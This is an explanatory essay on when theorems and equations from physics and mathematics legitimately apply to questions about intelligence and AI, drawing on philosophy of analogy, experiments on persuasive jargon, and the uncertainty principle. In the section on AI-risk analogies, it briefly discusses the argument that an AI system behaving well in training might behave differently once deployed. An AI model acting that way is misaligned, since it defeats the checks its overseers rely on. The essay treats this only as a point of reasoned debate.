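# When results from physics and mathematics apply to questions about intelligence, and when they mislead

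## What it means for a result to carry over

People arguing about minds and artificial intelligence (AI) often cite results from physics or mathematics, such as the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, the second law of thermodynamics or a theorem of logic, to support conclusions about what a brain or a machine can do. Philosophers who study such reasoning call the field a result comes from the "source" and the field someone applies it to the "target" (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013).

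Some people argue that nobody will ever verify that an AI system is safe, because Gödel proved in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some truths of arithmetic unproved. But the theorem is about axioms and proofs in arithmetic, not about safety or AI systems. To apply it, somebody has to explain which axioms and which statement about the system it is supposed to be true of. That explanation can be wrong even though the theorem is true, so people can't settle the question by pointing out that Gödel's result is a theorem, as they often try to do.

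A computer program is a mathematical object, and some theorems are true of programs in exactly the sense that others are true of numbers. It is therefore too quick to dismiss the use of mathematics and physics to study intelligence as only an analogy, as people often do. Analogies can also be strong enough to support predictions, as when engineers predicted the stresses in planned structures by measuring water in pipes.

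*Is AI Physical?*, an essay in favour of using physics to study AI, makes a milder claim of the same kind. It suggests that physics can set limits on what anyone can predict about intelligent systems, much as physicists have "no-go theorems", proofs that something is impossible. For example, it says nobody can list all the ways an AI system might interact with the world, because outcomes depend so sensitively on starting conditions. That may be true, but sensitivity of this sort is a mathematical property of particular equations, and someone would have to show that an AI system in its surroundings has it. Even then, it would mostly limit detailed forecasts. The weather is sensitive in this way, but we can still predict that London will not reach 100 degrees tomorrow. The essay also warns that theorists overvalue simplicity and that the techniques of physics may turn out to be useful for AI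 only here and there.

A result can bear on a new subject in three ways. The new subject may be an *instance* of a theorem, which means that it meets every condition the theorem assumes. The theorem is then true of it, and the only work is to check the conditions. The original subject and the new one may instead have *shared equations*, which means that models of the same mathematical form describe both, although the things described differ. Applying the result then requires evidence that the new subject obeys the equation over the range that matters. Or there may be only a *loose comparison*, where the two subjects have some words or a general impression in common, but nobody has stated any mathematics that covers both. A loose comparison may give someone a good idea, but it cannot establish anything.

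### Instances, and some vocabulary

A theorem is a statement that mathematicians have derived, without gaps, from stated conditions. The derivation is its proof and the conditions are its hypotheses. (The word is unlucky, since scientists also use it for a guess they mean to test. "Conjecture" is a safer name for the guess.)

A small theorem about how AI systems learn has all these parts. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a picture into an output such as a label. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, where a slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training consists largely of repeatedly moving every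 parameter a little way against its slope.

If the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero, then a step against the gradient lowers the loss for some step size. In the proof for a single parameter *w* with slope *g*, a step of size ε moves *w* to *w* − ε*g*. The loss changes by −ε*g*² plus an error that shrinks faster than ε because the loss is smooth. For small enough ε, the first term outweighs the error, and since *g*² is positive, the loss falls.

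A network with a smooth loss meets the conditions of this theorem exactly, so no experiment could show that the theorem fails to apply to it. But the theorem guarantees only that *some* step size will lower the loss, and engineers have to pick a particular one. Suppose the loss is *w*² and *w* is 1, so that the slope is 2. A step size of 0.1 takes *w* to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64, while a step size of 1.5 takes *w* to −2 and raises the loss to 4. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that repeated steps will reach the lowest possible loss. And many real networks fail the smoothness condition slightly, because their formulas have corners, where there is no single slope. Training usually works on them anyway, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why.

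Confusing "for some" with "for all" causes more trouble with negative results. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves all equations of the fifth degree. But the fifth-degree equation *x*⁵ = 32 can be solved by taking the fifth root, which gives *x* = 2. When no method works for all cases, one may still work for the case at hand, or for nearly every case that anyone cares about.

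It also matters which object a theorem is meant to cover. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text; chatbots run on language models with further training. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes the results and chooses again. Many agents today consist of a language model, some tools such as a web browser, and a program that runs them in a loop. The language model is a formula that someone could in principle print out, but we have no such formula for the agent's surroundings, which include websites and people. A theorem that is true of the model may therefore have no clear meaning for what the agent does in those surroundings.

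### Shared equations

The standard example comes from plumbing and electricity. Ohm's law relates the voltage difference Δ*v* along a wire to the current *i* and a constant resistance *R*:

Δ*v* = *iR*

Poiseuille's law relates the pressure difference Δ*p* along a pipe to the volume of fluid that passes per second, *V̇*, and a constant *k*:

Δ*p* = *V̇k*

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one equation represents both systems. A result derived for one can therefore carry over to the other. Suppose two pipes with constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are joined end to end. The same flow passes through both and the pressure differences add up, so the pair acts like one pipe with constant *k*₁ + *k*₂. The derivation needs only the form of the law and the fact that no fluid disappears on the way. Charge does not disappear in a wire either, so the derivation also holds for two wires joined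 end to end, with resistance in place of *k*.

Pipes and wires share this equation but differ in other ways. Doubling a wire's radius cuts its resistance to a quarter, because the current has four times the cross-section to pass through, but doubling a pipe's radius cuts *k* to a sixteenth, because a wider pipe also has proportionally less of the slow fluid near its wall. A plumber who used the electrician's rule would be wrong by a factor of four, even though both laws are correct. Poiseuille's law also holds only for slow, smooth flow. Once the flow becomes turbulent, the pressure difference rises more than in proportion to the flow rate, and an ordinary copper wire has no equivalent of this change.

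Heat is the more instructive case because the shared equation misled people about what heat is. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists and physicists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that no process could create or destroy. This picture works very well for conduction. The heat that flows through a slab each second is proportional to the temperature difference across it, as current is to voltage. Heat that enters a section of a metal bar stays there and warms it unless it flows out. Joseph Fourier's equation for conduction, published in full in 1822, follows from those two statements, and engineers still use it.

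The fluid theory of heat ran into trouble where work was involved. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon with a blunt tool gave off heat for as long as the boring went on, which is hard to explain if the metal held a fixed stock of fluid. In the 1840s James Joule used falling weights to churn water with a paddle, measured how much the water warmed, and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. A steam engine turns heat into work, so less heat reaches the condenser than left the boiler. Sadi Carnot had compared the engine to a waterwheel in 1824, assuming that all the heat reaches the cold end just as all the water reaches the bottom of the wheel. The conversion of some heat into work is a critical difference, one that removes something the original explanation depends on. The difference has no effect in a bar that does no work, which is why Fourier's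 equation still held after the fluid theory that had made it seem natural was abandoned.

So using the equation may be justified for one purpose but not for another, and the mathematics alone will not show which. *What's the point of the math?*, an essay on mathematical models of real-world matters, notes that a model's assumptions determine its mathematical results. If those assumptions are false of the system being modeled, a correct derivation does not make the results true of it.

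In a well-known case from psychology, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed in 2005 that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by more than about 2.9 to 1. They derived the number from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used for convection in a heated fluid. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking*, a 2013 critique, concludes that anyone who applies differential equations to a natural or social phenomenon must justify doing so by theory, evidence or both. Without that justification, the two phenomena do not share an equation, and only a loose comparison connects them.

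### Suggesting a conjecture and supporting it

A loose comparison can still be good enough to suggest an experiment. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metals. He had no equation for either, but he knew that metal points attract the laboratory fluid, and the shared properties gave him reason to think that they might attract lightning too. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made."

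An analogy used in this way suggests a conjecture, and if the conjecture is wrong, the experiment will usually show it. A bad suggestion wastes some effort, and occasionally a lot. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as being like tuning forks and spent years searching for the matching patterns in the light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained that light in a different way.

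Using an analogy to support a conjecture is more demanding, because the analogy now stands in for the test. The features that source and target have in common must bear on the feature that someone wants to infer, and a long list of resemblances does not ensure this. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. It was a modest conclusion, and even so John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument, because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter. (Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an analogy does lend support, and disagree about them.)

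Claims that something is impossible are harder to confirm than Reid's claim, which a telescope or a probe could in time have proved right. No experiment can show that AI systems will never be verified. Someone who argues from Gödel that verification is impossible therefore cannot offer the comparison as a suggestion and leave the rest to testing. The argument itself has to establish the conclusion, so it must show either that verifying AI systems is an instance of what Gödel's theorem covers, or that the two cases share equations supported by good evidence.

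### The pull of an equation

Readers may not notice when the connecting step is missing. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults recruited online, all with a master's degree or a doctorate and some experience of reading research reports. Each read two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the symbols could stand for.

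On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The advantage depended on their training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The effect is real in these data but small compared with the differences between participants. The advantage each participant gave the abstract with the equation had a standard deviation of 21 points. Sixteen people with medical degrees are too few to show anything about medicine. People who had read more than a hundred reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between ten and a hundred, so experience did not help. Eriksson is careful about the cause, because people with science degrees differ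 from others in more than their knowledge of mathematics, and the experiment could not separate those differences.

There seems to be no published attempt to repeat Eriksson's experiment with equations. Researchers have repeated similar experiments, with mixed results. In an online study with 430 participants, reported in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that less expert readers gave to bad explanations, while experts marked such explanations down. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried three times to reproduce a similar effect of irrelevant scientific jargon, with much the same materials as the original study, and failed each time. Eriksson's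 result is best treated as suggestive evidence from one experiment, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

AI systems that grade mathematics may have a similar weakness. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested such systems as graders of university-level proofs and found that two of them gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical formatting (correlations of 0.169 and 0.157). A third, GPT-5.2 Pro, showed no significant tendency to do so. Unlike Eriksson's experiment, these correlations do not isolate the effect of the symbols.

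*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) helps explain why technical language persuades. Across nine experiments with 6,698 people, jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, meaning that they restated what they were supposed to explain. Readers could see the gap in a circular explanation but assumed that the technical terms filled it, even when the experimenters had made the terms up. This illusion shrank when readers had to answer a question about the missing step or write their own explanation.

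## How to test whether a result carries over

Writing out the missing step is hard because philosophers disagree about what it has to contain. An old proposal is to count resemblances, but the count depends on how we list the properties. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, we can expect them to agree in about nine tenths of the rest. The Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, which we could count as one resemblance, or as four if we add that gravity holds both in their orbits, that both orbits are ellipses and that both planets have a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that people who present an analogy choose which resemblances to mention, so the ones we hear about are not a fair sample.

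Since the 1960s, philosophers and psychologists have proposed better tests than counting. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed one of them, so his criticisms of the others may not be impartial.

### Likeness and structure

The philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy in science. First, the source and the target must share properties that people could observe before they had a theory of either, such as the echoing of sound and the reflection of light. Second, in the source, these shared properties must be causally connected to the property that someone wants to infer in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

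Each requirement excludes good arguments. Numbers don't cause anything, so requiring a causal link would exclude every analogy in mathematics. It would also have excluded Franklin's argument about lightning, since he knew of no cause that linked his twelve properties to the attraction of metal points. Requiring observable likeness counts against comparing gravity with electric force. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that this comparison has been very fruitful, because the two fields obey the same law apart from a sign. What counts as "essential" depends on the purpose of the argument. Hesse held that comparing heat to a fluid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved, but the comparison still gives the right equation for a metal bar that does no work.

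In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of *structure-mapping*, an analogy matches relations rather than properties. Water and electric current look nothing alike, but a difference in pressure makes water flow as a difference in voltage makes current flow. According to Gentner's *systematicity principle*, an analogy is better when the matching relations are themselves connected, for instance by cause and effect, and facts that belong to such a connected system are the most likely to carry over.

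It is easy to find the same structure in unrelated things. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with" (has the same length as), applied to line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If swan A has the same colour as swan B, then B has the same colour as A, and if B also has the same colour as C, then so does A. The same is true of congruent segments. But the fact that swans of the same colour often live in groups is no reason to expect segments of the same length to occur in groups.

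Extra shared structure can even make an argument look stronger when it should weaken it. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives us some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is probably colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it matches Antarctica more fully today. By the systematicity principle, the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars today than for life on the warmer, ancient Mars. But cold makes life harder, so they should be weaker evidence for life on Mars today.

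Structure-mapping is mainly an account of how people make analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes systematicity as a preference that people have, and adds that they must still evaluate the inferences they reach. The match must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what is known about the target, and sometimes the inference should also be relevant to a goal. These checks are sensible, but people often use analogies when they know very little about the target, and then even a wrong inference is unlikely to contradict what they know.

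The fact that an analogy comes to mind is weak evidence that a result carries over, because surface resemblance affects which analogies people think of. Gentner reports an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy, in a situation that paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with only 30% when it did not.

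### Rectangles and boxes

Bartha's *articulation model* has two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer. In mathematics this connection is a proof. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. To test the second condition, we list what the proof depends on and look for each item in the target. At least one must hold there, and we must not know of any that fails, since that would be a critical difference.

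*Norton’s material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) illustrates the model with the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. By analogy, we might conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same total edge length.

Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. A rectangle with sides *x* and *y* has a perimeter of 2(*x* + *y*), so if the perimeter is fixed, *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*. Then *y* is *c* − *x*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). The area is zero when *x* is 0 or *c* and positive in between, so it peaks between those values. Because the curve is smooth, its slope is zero at the peak. The slope is *c* − 2*x*, which is zero only when *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* is also *c*/2, and the rectangle is a square. If *c* is 10, the square has an area of 25, a 4-by-6 rectangle has 24 and a 1-by-9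 rectangle has 9.

The proof uses the formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is constant, and the rule that the slope is zero at a peak. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes. The volume is *xyz*, the total edge length is 4(*x* + *y* + *z*), and a smooth function of two variables has zero slope in both directions at a peak. Bartha concludes that the conjecture is plausible, meaning worth investigating.

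In this case the investigation is short. Hold the height *z* fixed. Then *x* + *y* is fixed too, so the base is an instance of the theorem about rectangles, and its area is largest when it is a square. Any box with two unequal sides can therefore gain volume if we make those sides equal, and the cube is the only box that cannot gain in this way. (Some box must have the largest volume, for much the same reason that some rectangle has the largest area.)

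The encyclopedia gives the same example with a fixed surface area instead of a fixed edge length. Fixing the surface area and the height does not fix *x* + *y*, so the proof just given fails, but the conclusion is still true. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner. Their sum is half the surface area, so it is fixed, and their product is *x*²*y*²*z*², the square of the volume. As before, three numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume is a cube.

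If a box has no lid, the best shape is half a cube. Two identical lidless boxes, placed mouth to mouth, form a closed box with twice the surface area and twice the volume. For a given surface area, a closed box holds the most when it is a cube, so each lidless box should be half of one. With 12 square metres of board, a lidless box with a base of 2 by 2 metres and a height of 1 metre holds 4 cubic metres, while a lidless cube holds about 3.7.

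| What the proof about rectangles uses | Closed box, fixed edge length | Closed box, fixed surface area | Lidless box, fixed surface area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size is the product of the sides | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The fixed quantity is a sum of the sides | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The fixed quantity treats all sides alike | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The slope is zero at a peak | Holds | Holds | Holds |
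| Best shape | Cube | Cube | Half a cube |

When a hypothesis fails, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Someone then has to look for another proof or a counterexample. There was another proof for the closed box with a fixed surface area and a counterexample for the lidless box.

Bartha's test also depends on what counts as a counterpart. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, show how easily someone can manufacture one. The area of a rectangle is *xy*, but it is also

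3*x*ⁿ⁻² + *x*ⁿ⁻¹*y*ⁿ⁻¹ − 3 sinⁿ⁻²(*y*)

with *n* = 2, because a number to the power zero is 1 and the two 3s cancel. With *n* = 3 and a third side *z*, the same pattern gives 3*x* + *x*²*y*²*z*² − 3 sin(*z*), and someone could infer "by analogy" that the cube makes this quantity largest. Bartha rules such formulas out because they no longer treat *x* and *y* alike, as the proof does. Cangiotti and Nappo reply with another formula that does treat them alike and is just as silly. They conclude that Hesse was right to insist on likenesses that mean something before anyone uses them in an argument.

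This is a good objection to defining counterparts by their form. But the new formula adds a length to the sixth power of a length, so it is not the volume of anything, and anyone who had to explain what the formula measures would soon notice this.

### Facts in place of rules

Norton doubts that a test of this kind can be complete. He argues that every general rule for analogies lets through some bad ones, and that each fix leaves something else to judgement. In his view, an analogy is good when some particular fact covers both the source and the target, and scientists have to investigate whether it does.

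His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright part. On Earth, the sun likewise lights mountain tops before it reaches the plains. Both happen because sunlight travels in straight lines and solid things cast shadows.

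Given that fact, the height of the mountains follows from geometry. Some of the points lay a tenth of the moon's radius *R* beyond the edge. The ray that lit such a peak grazed the surface at the edge, at a right angle to the radius there, so by Pythagoras's theorem the peak was √(*R*² + (*R*/10)²), or about 1.005*R*, from the moon's centre. The mountain was therefore about half a percent of the radius high. Galileo took the radius to be about 1,000 miles and, rounding down, got a height of more than four miles.

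The moon also has large dark areas that look like seas, but they hold no water, and no law of optics implies that they do. The Earth and the moon are equally alike whether we are arguing for seas or for mountains, so their overall resemblance can't be what made the argument for mountains a good one.

Engineers test analogies in the way Norton recommends. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses both momentum and heat to the wall. The Reynolds analogy assumes that the same process carries both, which gives the equation *f*/8 = *St*. Here *f* is the friction factor, calculated from the drop in pressure along the tube, and *St* is the Stanton number, which expresses the rate of heat transfer. Pressure is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so the equation would save a lot of work if it were true. Measurements show that it is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and that it fails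 for liquids and for laminar (smooth) flow.

The same analogy can also succeed on one question and fail on another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. On this model, a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* particles in total should split at the slightest disturbance once *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42. Uranium-238 has 92 protons and a value of about 36, so it should be fairly easy to split, and it is. But the model places the energy levels of an excited nucleus too far apart.

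Replying to a draft of Norton's book, Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule but objects that the fact Norton asks for is often discovered last. In the case of rectangles and boxes, the fact is that positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Someone who already knew this would not need the analogy. But checking what the proof about rectangles uses could show a person who didn't know it that the conjecture about boxes was worth trying. On Norton's account, that person had no good reason to think so.

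Bartha and Norton both seem to be right, but about different questions. Bartha wants to know which conjectures deserve more work, and for that purpose it may be enough that we know of no critical difference. But someone who claims that a theorem has settled what AI systems can do needs the kind of fact Norton has in mind, namely that the system satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. Knowing of no critical difference isn't enough for that claim, because the less we know about a system, the fewer differences we will know of.

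Some successful analogies in physics seem to be supported only by mathematical form, which is awkward for Hesse and Bartha. The philosopher Mark Steiner collected examples from the early twentieth century. Erwin Schrödinger, for instance, guessed a wave equation for fast-moving particles by replacing the symbols in relativity's energy formula according to a recipe that had no known physical reason to work. Steiner thought the success of such guesses should puzzle us. Bartha responds by breaking each example into steps and showing that at least one step has a physical basis.

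Doreen Fraser describes a case where this answer seems to fail. Physicists use methods called the renormalization group to work out how the description of a system changes with scale. These methods developed through analogies between the theory of large collections of particles and the theory of elementary particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fraser finds that the two subjects differ so much physically that the reasoning must have rested on mathematical form alone.

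These cases are good evidence that a formal resemblance can lead to a correct guess, but we can't infer from them how often it does, because people remember the successes. A resemblance can also lead to a wrong guess. Every polygon has as many corners as edges, which suggests, one dimension up, that every solid with flat faces has as many edges as faces. But a cube has twelve edges and six faces. Physicists could also check their guesses by experiment. Schrödinger's equation gave slightly wrong energies for the electron in a hydrogen atom because it leaves out a property of electrons called spin. Physicists later found that the equation suits particles without spin.

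### Six checks

The checks below are this report's synthesis of all these accounts. None of the philosophers above proposed them in this form.

1. State the result with its hypotheses. "The square has the largest area" is not a theorem, because without a fixed perimeter there is no largest rectangle. Popular versions of famous results often leave the hypotheses out.

2. Find which hypotheses the proof uses. Sometimes a proof needs less than the theorem assumes, and then the result covers more cases than it seems to. Where someone borrows an equation rather than a theorem, the thing to examine is the explanation of why the source obeys it.

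3. Say what each hypothesis corresponds to in the target, and how someone could measure it. The Reynolds analogy does well here, because engineers can measure both sides of the equation. If an argument about a neural network relies on its "energy" or "temperature", somebody has to say which quantity in the network that is and how to obtain its value. Until then, it is only a loose comparison.

4. Ask whether each hypothesis holds in the target, and how badly it fails if it does not. Some conclusions survive a small failure almost intact. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees only on a flat surface, but someone surveying a field can ignore the curvature of the Earth. Other conclusions collapse completely. If you cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, you can't cover the rest with dominoes, because each domino covers a black square and a white one, and opposite corners have the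 same colour. If you cut off one corner and the square next to another corner instead, so that one is black and one is white, you can.

5. Translate the conclusion back into the terms of the original question, with its quantifiers ("for some", "for all") and its magnitudes, and ask whether it answers that question. A limit may be real and still be too far away to matter. No car can travel faster than light, but that doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular car can reach 200 kilometres per hour. The distance between a theoretical limit and what real systems do or need is the *slack*. When it is large, the limit tells us very little about those systems.

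6. Run the argument on a case with a known answer. If it would equally establish something that we know to be false, it is guilty of *proving too much*. In 1934 the French zoologist Antoine Magnan reported that, by the laws of air resistance used in aviation, insects could not fly. Insects do fly, so one of the assumptions had to be false of them, even before anyone knew which. For an argument that no machine can do a certain thing, the obvious cases to try are people, and machines that already do it.

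### Analogies about AI risk

People who discuss the dangers of AI have compared it to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) argues that they should largely stop relying on such comparisons. He accepts analogies that explain an idea, but objects that people mistake analogies for arguments and form a detailed picture of future AI systems without being given any reason to believe it.

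Barnett also suspects that people choose analogies for the mood they create. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, once passed on a comparison between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear your face off when grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that careful rearing can fail, which is enough to argue that something similar is possible with AI, but not that it is likely.

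Barnett makes a similar complaint about a more serious comparison, with human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but modern humans use contraception. The argument is that an AI system that behaves well in training may likewise behave quite differently once people use it in the real world. Barnett cites an objection by Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, that modern humans learn in the modern world from birth, rather than growing up in an ancient environment and then moving to a new one. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two systems with different training, but the argument needs one system that behaves differently after its training is over. If Pope is right, this is a critical difference, although evolution might still be a useful comparison for some other purpose.

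Arguments about policy have the same weakness. The post *analogy bank for ai safety* gives a typical example: AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. As the post explains, this works only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the relevant ways. The stated similarity is not enough, because the printing press might also have done more harm than good, and few people now wish that governments had regulated books like cigarettes. There may be other good reasons to regulate AI.

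The best reply to Barnett is that anyone forecasting systems that don't exist yet has to reason from things that do. Barnett himself expects AI systems to fit into society much as people do, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. But he had to choose which trends to extend, and to assume that the future will resemble the past in those respects. Someone who says "it will be like raising a chimpanzee" at least states the comparison openly, so critics can say where it fails to hold.

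This is a fair defence of using analogies, but it doesn't turn a loose comparison into evidence. The chimpanzee comparison becomes more useful when someone asks why a chimpanzee is more dangerous than a retriever. This is largely because people have bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, for thousands of years to live with people. The question for AI is then whether training is more like breeding, which changes the kind of animal being raised, or more like raising the animal. Researchers can study that question by experimenting on trained networks, after which comparisons with either animal add little.

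## The uncertainty principle, in signals and in claims about AI

Physicists can't use quantum mechanics to predict exactly where an electron will turn up, only how probable each result is. If they prepare many electrons in the same way and measure the position of each, the results scatter around an average. The standard deviation of these results, Δ*x*, describes how widely they scatter. An electron's momentum (its mass times its velocity) has a spread Δ*p* in the same sense. Werner Heisenberg argued in 1927 that the two spreads cannot both be small. In its modern form, his relation is

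Δ*x* · Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*/2

where *ħ*, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If Δ*x* is about the width of an atom, the electron's velocity has a spread of at least 600 kilometres per second or so. For a one-milligram grain of sand with a Δ*x* of a thousandth of a millimetre, the smallest possible spread in velocity is so low that the grain would not cross the width of an atom in a thousand years. For objects of that size, the slack is enormous.

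In 1929 Howard Robertson extended the relation to other pairs of quantities. In quantum mechanics an operator, a rule that turns one function into another, represents each measurable quantity. The position operator multiplies a function *f*(*x*) by *x*. The momentum operator takes the function's slope *f*′ and multiplies it by −*iħ*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The order of the steps matters. If we multiply by *x* and then take the slope, we get *f* + *xf*′, but if we take the slope and then multiply by *x*, we get only *xf*′. For operators *A* and *B*, the difference *AB* − *BA* is their commutator, and Robertson's relation is

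σ*_A* · σ*_B* ≥ ½ |⟨*AB* − *BA*⟩|

where σ stands for a standard deviation and the angle brackets for an average over the particle's state. The commutator of position and momentum is *iħ* in every state, which gives Heisenberg's *ħ*/2. But an electron's left-to-right position and its up-and-down momentum have a commutator of zero, so nothing stops both from being sharp. Two quantities don't obey an uncertainty relation merely because they are hard to know together. Somebody has to define the operators and work out the commutator.

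### Spread and disturbance

People often explain the principle by the observer effect, the idea that measuring a thing disturbs it. To see an electron, we have to bounce light off it, which changes the electron's momentum. Heisenberg himself used an example like this in 1927.

But the relation above holds even if nobody measures the same electron twice. Physicists can measure position on half of the electrons and momentum on the other half, and the two spreads will still obey it. No position measurement has then disturbed any of the electrons whose momentum they measured. Disturbance is also common where quantum mechanics plays no part. A cold thermometer cools the soup, and a pressure gauge lets a little air out of the tyre. We can usually reduce such effects with a better instrument, whereas no instrument reduces the spreads in Heisenberg's relation. (Quantum mechanics does limit how gently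 anyone can measure, but physicists describe those limits with other inequalities.)

### The same theorem for sounds

Most of Heisenberg's relation is a theorem about functions, and it applies to sounds as well as electrons. Let *f*(*t*) be the strength of a sound at time *t*, scaled so that its total energy, the integral of *f*² over all time, is 1. We set the clock so that the average time, weighted by energy, is zero. The spread in time σ*_t* is then given by

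σ*_t*² = ∫ *t*²*f*² d*t*

Joseph Fourier's methods let us write the sound as a sum of pure tones. The slope of a pure tone is proportional to its angular frequency ω, so taking the slope of the whole sound multiplies the strength of each tone by ω. The energy of a signal is also the same whether we add it up over time or over frequency (Parseval's theorem). The spread in frequency σ*_ω* is therefore given by

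σ*_ω*² = ∫ *f*′² d*t*

The next step is integration by parts. By the product rule, the slope of *tf*² is *f*² + 2*tff*′. If we integrate this over all time, we get the value of *tf*² at the end minus its value at the start. The proof needs this difference to be zero, and it is zero if the sound dies away fast enough in both directions. Since *f*² integrates to 1, we then have 0 = 1 + 2∫ *tff*′ d*t*, so

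∫ *tff*′ d*t* = −½

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality finishes the proof. For any two functions, the square of the integral of their product is at most the product of the integrals of their squares. Applied to *tf* and *f*′, it gives ¼ ≤ σ*_t*² σ*_ω*², or

σ*_t* · σ*_ω* ≥ ½

An angular frequency is 2π times a frequency in hertz, so in hertz the bound is 1/(4π), or about 0.08. A click with a time spread of 10 milliseconds therefore has a frequency spread of at least about 8 Hz. The engineer Dennis Gabor introduced this limit into the theory of communication in 1946, and showed that a burst of tone with a bell-shaped envelope reaches it exactly. (For a burst of tone, engineers keep only the positive frequencies and measure the spread around the tone. The signal then takes complex values and |*f*|² replaces *f*², but the proof is otherwise the same.)

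The limit applies to the sound, not to what a listener can learn about it. A bell-shaped burst may have a spread of 8 Hz around 440 Hz, but a clean recording would let us locate the centre much more precisely than that, just as we can find the middle of a wide, symmetrical hill to within a metre.

If we replace time with position and frequency with wave number *k*, the number of radians a wave turns through per metre, the same proof gives σ*_x* · σ*_k* ≥ ½. In 1924 Louis de Broglie proposed that a particle's momentum is *ħk*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *ħ* then gives Heisenberg's relation. The physical claim is de Broglie's proposal, which experiments have confirmed. The rest is mathematics that applies to a fading sound as well as to an electron.

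The condition at the boundary is easy to overlook, but the bound can fail without it. Suppose time runs only from −½ to ½ and *f* is 1 throughout. Then *tf*² rises from −½ to ½, so the difference between its end values, which should be zero, is 1. The slope is zero everywhere, so ∫ *f*′² d*t* is zero, and its product with any spread in time is zero rather than at least a quarter. This case matters for one of the claims about AI below.

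### Content and style in AI-written text

Teachers and publishers would like to know whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that perfect detection is impossible and compares the limit to Heisenberg's. The proposed relation is

Δ*C* · Δ*S* ≳ *K*

where Δ*C* is the uncertainty in a text's content, Δ*S* is the variability of its style, and *K* is a positive number that reflects the diversity of human language. The more certainty a detector extracts about who wrote a text, the idea goes, the more the text must lose in naturalness.

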